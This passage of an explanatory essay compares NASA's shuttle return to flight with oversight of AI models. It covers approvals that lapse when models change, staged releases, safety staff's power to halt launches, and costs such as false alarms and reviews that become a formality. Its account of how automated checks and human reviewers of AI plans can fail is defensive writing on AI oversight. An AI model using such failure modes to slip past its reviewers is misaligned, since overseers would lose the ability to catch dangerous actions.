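**Renewal when the model changes.** An approval could name the model version it covers and lapse when the vendor replaces that version. Before renewing it, the team would test the new model on a fixed set of past tasks, including some where the old model made mistakes. Vendors update their models often, so a team might let approvals carry over for work that is easy to undo and repeat the tests only for work that is hard to undo.

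### Remedies for AI companies

Barkett and colleagues recommend that the companies developing the models gather new evidence of safety for each generation, treating earlier releases "as precedent rather than proof." Companies would release a model in stages and move to the next stage only when evidence showed that it was safe. Before a release, staff would carry out a "pre-mortem," in which they imagine that the release has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure.

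Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. The company would have to answer the staff's objections in writing and pass them up by a separate route. Outside the companies, they want investigators modelled on America's National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full, and an anonymous reporting system like aviation's.

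They warn that more rules alone are unlikely to work, because drift happens among people who follow the rules. STS-121 supports the warning. NASA recorded the objections and its administrator, Griffin, answered them, yet the shuttle flew with the hazard unresolved. Giving the objectors the power to stop the launch would have changed the outcome, but someone must eventually decide when experts disagree. Griffin said NASA would not need an administrator if it flew only when everyone agreed.

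A rule that requires evidence of safety is also hard to apply. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators cannot verify that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. A company that took the rule literally might never release anything, but the rule would add little if the company accepted whatever tests it had. They propose more research into how models work internally. Until that research succeeds, a company can at least write down before testing which results would stop a release.

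### What the remedies cost

NASA's return to flight took two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion. Crippen and colleagues thought it was unclear what the agency had accomplished with the money, and that better management might have left enough to remove other hazards from the orbiter. They also criticised NASA for promising to carry out all the Board's recommendations before comparing them with risks it already knew about. Delay can also shift schedule pressure to later flights. Griffin feared that grounding the Shuttle in 2006 would crowd the remaining flights into its last years.

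Frequent warnings are another drawback. Suppose one AI-made plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automated check catches 90 percent of the dangerous plans but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The check will raise about 55 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer who learns that nearly all alarms are false will soon start dismissing them quickly, and may dismiss the real one too.

Reviews can also become a formality. Crippen and colleagues describe a NASA document on accepting risk that staff revised several times in early 2005. It listed risks that NASA had "accepted," but gave no reasons and had no authors or signatures. Expiring approvals could also become a formality if people copied last month's reason into this month's form. A manager can look for this by checking how often reviewers refuse a renewal or narrow the permission, and whether they still catch planted flaws.

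All these checks take more work as the number of plans grows, which is a reason to save the strictest ones for actions that nobody can undo. In the online shop, corrections to invoice dates could go through with automatic tests and occasional spot checks. A request to change customer records would wait until someone other than the usual reviewer had compared it with the shop's original rules.
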